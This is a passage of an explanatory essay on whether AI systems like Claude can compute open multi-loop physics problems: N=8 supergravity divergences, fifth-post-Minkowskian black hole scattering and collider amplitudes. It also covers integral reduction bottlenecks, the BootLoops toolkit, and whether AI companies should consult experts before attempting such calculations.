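However, designing a molecule doesn't require an exact simulation. Chemists use approximations whose computing time grows much more slowly with the size of the molecule, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without following every atom as the protein folds. AlphaFold is a better example of what worried von Hippel than the nine-loop answer could have been, because it avoided a computationally demanding simulation in a field much closer to nanobots. He had pointed out in August that AlphaFold depends on labelled data. That explains how it avoided the simulation,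 but the example is still relevant. Such cases are better evidence on whether AI can get around the computation needed to simulate molecules than results in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory.

The nine-loop result is more relevant to harmful projects that people discount because few have the skill and patience to carry them out, even though the recipe is published and the computing power needed is modest. If the main obstacle at nine loops was expert labour, Claude's success is some evidence that AI can supply such labour, at least for work it can do and test entirely on a computer.

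## Which parts of the challenge remain unmet?

Three of the four problems that von Hippel named in August are still open. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have determined whether N=8 supergravity gives infinite answers at seven loops, or completed a calculation one loop past the state of the art in gravitational-wave or collider physics. AI has begun to help simplify integrals, a step that these problems share.

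### N=8 supergravity at seven loops

N=8 supergravity adds eight copies of supersymmetry to Einstein's theory of gravity. The momentum in a loop has no upper limit, so a loop integral can be infinite, which physicists call an ultraviolet divergence. In QCD, they can absorb the infinities into a few quantities they have to measure anyway, such as the coupling. In gravity, each new kind of divergence needs a new term in the theory, called a counterterm, whose strength only an experiment could determine. If the theory needs infinitely many counterterms, it can't predict what happens at very high energies.

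If all the divergences cancelled instead, the result would be a finite theory of gravity with point particles. Bern, Carrasco and colleagues (2018) argue in *Ultraviolet Properties of N = 8 Supergravity at Five Loops* that such a theory would imply an undiscovered symmetry or structure.

Units determine which counterterm can appear at which loop order. Einstein's theory starts with two derivatives of the gravitational field. Each loop adds a factor of Newton's constant, whose units in four dimensions require two more derivatives, so an $L$-loop counterterm has $2L+2$ derivatives. Physicists write the candidate counterterms using the curvature $R$, which contains two derivatives, and additional derivatives $D$. The term $R^4$ has eight derivatives, so it can appear at three loops, and $D^8R^4$ has sixteen, so it can appear at seven.

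Supersymmetry and another symmetry, $E_{7(7)}$, rule out the candidates with fewer derivatives. $D^8R^4$ is the first that physicists believe is consistent with both, so seven loops is the first loop order at which the theory could diverge.

But a divergence that the symmetries allow doesn't have to occur. The known symmetries allow an $R^4$ divergence at three loops in N=4 supergravity, a less symmetric theory than N=8, and a $D^2R^4$ divergence at four loops in N=5. Physicists did both calculations and found no divergence. *Stanley Deser 19th March 1931* (2026), a memoir of the supergravity pioneer, lists these two results next to the seven-loop case in N=8, which it marks "unknown".

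Bern and colleagues looked for the same counterterm at five loops by changing the number of dimensions. In $D$ dimensions each loop requires $D-2$ more derivatives, so the total number of derivatives at $L$ loops is $(D-2)L+2$. At five loops this equals sixteen when $D=24/5$. A fractional dimension has no physical meaning, but the formulas for the integrals still work.

They wanted to find the critical dimension, the lowest one in which the amplitude diverges. From two to four loops it was $4+6/L$, the same as in N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory. This formula stays above 4 for every L, so a theory that followed it at all loop orders would be finite in four dimensions. If $D^8R^4$ diverges, the critical dimension is $2+14/L$, which reaches 4 at seven loops. The two formulas agree at four loops, so five loops was the first order that could distinguish them.

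| Loops | If the super-Yang-Mills pattern continues | If $D^8R^4$ diverges | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 4.33 | — |
| 7 | 4.86 | 4.0 | — |

The theory diverged in 4.8 dimensions, so there was no unexpected cancellation. The final expression contains two integrals, which are both positive and appear with the same sign, so they can't cancel each other.

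This makes a seven-loop divergence in four dimensions more plausible but doesn't settle the question, as Bern and colleagues explain. N=4 and N=5 supergravity both have an $R^4$ divergence at one loop in eight dimensions. The same counterterm would appear at three loops in four dimensions, yet both theories are finite there.

To do a direct calculation at seven loops, physicists would first need the integrand, the expression to be integrated over all the loop momenta. They usually get it with the double copy, which builds gravity integrands from those of gauge theories such as N=4 super-Yang-Mills. They would then expand the integrand for very large loop momenta, reduce the resulting integrals to a small independent set and add up the coefficients. Gravity has no colour charge, so they can't use a planar limit to discard most of the diagrams. Even at five loops, the first integrand they found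 was too unwieldy to integrate, and they had to construct a better one.

In 2018, Bern and colleagues wrote that direct analysis at seven loops "would seem out of reach". Seven loops is also two more than they had calculated, while Claude went only one loop past the previous record. More recent work has gone in other directions. For example, *Three-Loop Five-Point CK-Dual Amplitudes and UV Structure* (2026) adds a fifth particle at three loops and lists four loops as a next step.

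There may be a shortcut, though. One of the two five-loop diagrams is a cube, and its coefficient is 1/48, where 48 is the number of the cube's symmetries. The other diagram is nonplanar and has 16 symmetries and a coefficient of 1/16. Both have twelve lines. Removing any line from the cube leaves the same planar four-loop diagram. Removing a line from the nonplanar one leaves that planar diagram in eight cases and a nonplanar one in four. The total weights are

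$$\text{planar: } \tfrac{12}{48}+\tfrac{8}{16}=\tfrac34, \qquad \text{nonplanar: } \tfrac{4}{16}=\tfrac14$$

Physicists had found this same three-to-one ratio by direct calculation at four loops. If the pattern continues, they might be able to work out the seven-loop divergence without building the integrand. An AI system that found a way to do this would come much closer to what von Hippel was asking for than Claude's nine-loop calculation did. But the pattern is a conjecture, and the question is whether something unexpected happens at seven loops.

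### Gravitational waves from two orbiting bodies

Physicists can learn about orbiting pairs of black holes by studying how two black holes scatter when they fly past each other. They expand the deflection angle in powers of Newton's constant $G$, which is called the post-Minkowskian (PM) expansion. The $n$th order corresponds to $n-1$ loops, so the current frontier, 5PM, is a four-loop calculation.

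Even the 5PM calculation is unfinished. Physicists sort its terms by the ratio of the two masses and separate conservative effects from those in which the pair loses energy to gravitational waves.

| Part of the 5PM calculation | Status |
|---|---|
| Leading and next-to-leading terms in the mass ratio | Complete, including energy loss |
| Last terms in the mass ratio, instantaneous forces only | Published December 2025 |
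| Last terms in the mass ratio, all conservative effects | Published January 2026, with an unsettled definition |
| Last terms in the mass ratio, with energy loss | Apparently still missing |

Bern, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) reported the December result in *Scattering Amplitudes and Conservative Binary Dynamics at O(G^5) without Self-Force Truncation*. Driesse, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) reported the January result in *Conservative Black Hole Scattering at Fifth Post-Minkowskian and Second Self-Force Order*.

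Both groups name the same bottleneck, integration-by-parts reduction, which is the step that von Hippel and Wilhelm had tried to speed up with FunSearch. It relies on the fact that the integral of a total derivative is zero. The simplest example has one loop and one particle of mass $m$:

$$I(a)=\int \frac{d^Dk}{(k^2+m^2)^a}$$

Integrating the derivative of $k/(k^2+m^2)^a$ gives zero, and working out that derivative gives

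$$I(a+1)=\frac{2a-D}{2a\,m^2}\,I(a)$$

Physicists therefore need to calculate only $I(1)$, the master integral, and can get the rest by multiplication. With four loops and many particles, a huge system of such equations replaces the one simple formula. Bern and colleagues reduced about a million integrals to about 4,000 master integrals.

Driesse and colleagues report that their reduction took about 3 million core-hours on a supercomputer in Berlin, even after they had sped it up about tenfold by choosing better master integrals. That is 186 times the processor time of Claude's direct bootstrap. At the 1 to 3 cents per core-hour that a university cluster might charge, the reduction would cost $30,000 to $90,000.

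The master integrals are the other difficulty. Polylogarithms are enough for the six-particle amplitude, but from 4PM on, some of the gravitational integrals need functions related to elliptic curves. At 5PM, some also need functions related to Calabi-Yau threefolds, more complicated shapes best known from string theory. The Calabi-Yau functions cancel out of the conservative results, and *Classical Gravitational Scattering from the Ultraviolet* (2026) shows that this isn't a coincidence. According to slides by Mao Zeng, who worked on the December result, they do appear when the pair loses energy, the part of the calculation that physicists haven't finished.

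Zvi Bern closed the Amplitudes 2026 conference with a talk on this frontier. In his blog post *Amplitudes 2026, Part II* (2026), von Hippel reports that, according to Bern, publicly available programs can't handle some of the remaining integrals. New methods are improving these programs. Bern wants to go beyond 5PM because effects such as the deformability of neutron stars only appear at higher loops. In late August, he and two colleagues ran a workshop on these integrals, and the University of Edinburgh (2026) listed machine learning among the workshop's topics.

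Some partial results go past four loops. Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that another speaker, Giulia Isabella, had a way to get six-loop contributions from a wave equation. He didn't say whether a partial result would meet his challenge. A complete 6PM calculation, which would need five loops, clearly would meet it.

### Collider physics

For processes at the Large Hadron Collider, physicists can calculate to more loops when there are fewer particles and fewer masses. Beyond the cases that Dixon lists, they have made progress on integrals for five massless particles at three loops in the planar limit. *Multi-loop Feynman Integrals* (Zhang, 2026) lists the papers behind this progress and one that calculates all the planar massless six-particle integrals at two loops.

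Once physicists have the integrals, they still have to reduce the amplitude to those integrals and find the coefficients, which are complicated fractions involving the momenta. To turn the amplitude into a prediction, they also have to include collisions that emit extra particles and know how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum.

Thomas Gehrmann told the Amplitudes conference that predictions accurate to 1% will probably require three loops. Calculating one more loop therefore has a more practical purpose than it does in N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory.

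Reduction is the bottleneck here too. *Speeding up Analytic Calculations in Theoretical Particle Physics via ML* (Wilhelm, 2026) describes a typical reduction of about 100,000 integrals to about 100 master integrals, which uses terabytes of memory and around a million processor-hours. The equations in the nine-loop calculation had plain numbers as coefficients, but in a collider calculation the coefficients depend on the momenta and on the dimension $D$. Physicists usually solve the equations many times for different values of these variables, then reconstruct the general formula.

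Physicists have also tried to use a bootstrap for QCD. Von Hippel called this "a dream of mine back in my hexagon function days" and was pleased that it now works at all. But as he understood it, the method still gives only the most complicated part of the answer, and the results he saw at the conference reproduced known amplitudes.

In another talk relevant to von Hippel's interest in computational limits, Michael Borinsky presented a theorem showing that physicists can compute certain classes of amplitudes in polynomial time. The work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of loops, even where the number of diagrams grows factorially. Von Hippel found the examples impressive but doubted that the method would extend to the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. If it did, this human result would be a better example of getting around a computational limit than Claude's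 nine-loop result.

### How these problems differ from nine loops

Von Hippel thought known methods would be enough, given the computing power. That is broadly true of these problems, but the methods for them are less complete than the bootstrap was.

| Problem | Is there a complete recipe? | Size | Available checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-particle amplitude at nine loops | Yes | 16,128 processor-hours for the direct bootstrap | Many surplus equations and a second method |
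| N=8 supergravity at seven loops | In principle, but building the integrand may be impractical | No good estimate, two loops past the five-loop calculation | Patterns from lower loops, a second integrand |
| Gravitational waves at five loops | In outline, but some functions and definitions are unsettled | Probably well over the 3 million hours for part of four loops | Low-velocity results, a second group |
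| One more loop for a collider process | In outline, but some master integrals may be new | Depends on the process, often a million hours or more | Known infinities, numerical values, a second group |

The answer to the supergravity problem is a single coefficient, and the main question is whether it is zero. A result of zero would be fairly convincing, and easier to trust than a nonzero one, because a mistake somewhere in a huge sum would usually spoil an exact cancellation and give a nonzero number. Physicists could test a nonzero result by removing lines from the diagrams and comparing with results at lower loops. But if an AI system had used the pattern from lower loops to find the answer, the comparison would no longer be an independent test.

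The gravitational calculation has good checks, but they cover only some of the answer. Driesse and colleagues compared their angle with results from the post-Newtonian expansion, which assumes that the black holes move slowly, and compared part of the angle with the December calculation. In the nine-loop bootstrap, by contrast, the known limits determined every coefficient.

Computing power also can't settle how to define a conservative effect. In the January calculation, part of the result became infinite when the black holes moved at about 94% of the speed of light relative to each other. Nothing physically special happens at that speed, so the infinity should have canceled, but under the usual definition it didn't. Driesse and colleagues proposed a new definition that makes the answer finite, but they acknowledge that its physical motivation is "opaque" and that it may miss some effects.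 An AI system could therefore calculate the conservative part perfectly under one definition and still not have what physicists need. The calculation with energy loss avoids this problem because its definition is clear.

### What BootLoops can do

*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a toolkit that gives a language model working programs for calculations like these. The model plans the calculation, runs the programs and writes any that are missing, but it never supplies a number itself. Schwartz used Claude, but other models can run the toolkit too.

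For reduction, BootLoops includes Kira, the program that Driesse and colleagues used, and Blade, which Schwartz's project converted to run without the commercial software Mathematica. The project also added two programs, Seedling and Winnow. Seedling chooses the equations in stages and, before a reduction starts, predicts how much memory it will need. Winnow can extract the equations for one group of integrals from a family too large to reduce as a whole.

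With these and other tools, Schwartz and Claude found formulas for thirty integrals with one to four loops. Fifteen were already in the literature, and the formulas agreed with the published results. Schwartz found no earlier calculation of the other fifteen. Several involve elliptic curves or Calabi-Yau threefolds, the kinds of geometry that make the gravitational integrals difficult. Some contribute to collider processes such as the production of two W bosons.

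Schwartz accepted a formula only if it matched a separate numerical calculation to at least thirty digits, at momenta that had not been used to find it. He notes that this is very strong numerical evidence but not a proof. Individual integrals are therefore like the nine-loop problem in that a formula is hard to find but easy to check.

The remaining problems are much larger, though. The biggest set of master integrals that Schwartz mentions has 98 members, compared with about 4,000 in the December calculation. His four-loop examples are "banana" integrals, in which five lines connect the same two points, so they depend on few variables. A physicist also can't use the thirty-digit test to check whether the integral belongs in the amplitude or has the right coefficient.

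Other groups are using AI on the same bottleneck. Berman, Charton and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient AI-Inspired Reduction of Feynman Integrals via Tube Seeding*, used machine learning to look for a more efficient way to choose the equations. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *AI methods for the analytic computation of Feynman integrals*, presented machine learning for finding symbol letters and an AI agent for choosing master integrals. *Agent-guided construction of Feynman integral bases* (November 2026) also concerns the choice of integrals and cites BootLoops. A tenfold improvement from a better choice, like the one Driesse and colleagues found by hand, would matter a lot when a reduction takes millions of hours.

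### Should AI companies contact researchers first?

Anthropic's staff approached Dixon only after Claude had finished, which surprised von Hippel. He asked them to contact a scientist first if they try any of the other problems. He wrote on 4gravitons that he felt lucky Dixon didn't seem angry with him, and that anger would have been understandable.

Besides politeness, his reasons for wanting a conversation beforehand were that it helps a company understand the problem correctly and plan how to verify the answer. Neither benefit mattered much at nine loops, because the papers defined the amplitude precisely and Dixon already had ways to test an answer.

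For the conservative part of 5PM, a company would first need to ask which definition to use. For N=8 supergravity, it would help to agree in advance on what evidence would make a nonzero coefficient believable. The team might need to save intermediate results or build a second integrand, which are easier to plan at the start than to add after a run of millions of processor-hours. Otherwise, experts could spend months on an answer they hadn't asked for and still not know whether it was right.

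If a company consults experts before testing its AI and one of them suggests a method, it becomes harder to tell how much the model did by itself. The company could reduce this problem by discussing only the definition and the checks, then publishing the correspondence. The experts could also keep some known values private and use them to test the answer, much as Schwartz held back some momenta when he tested his formulas.
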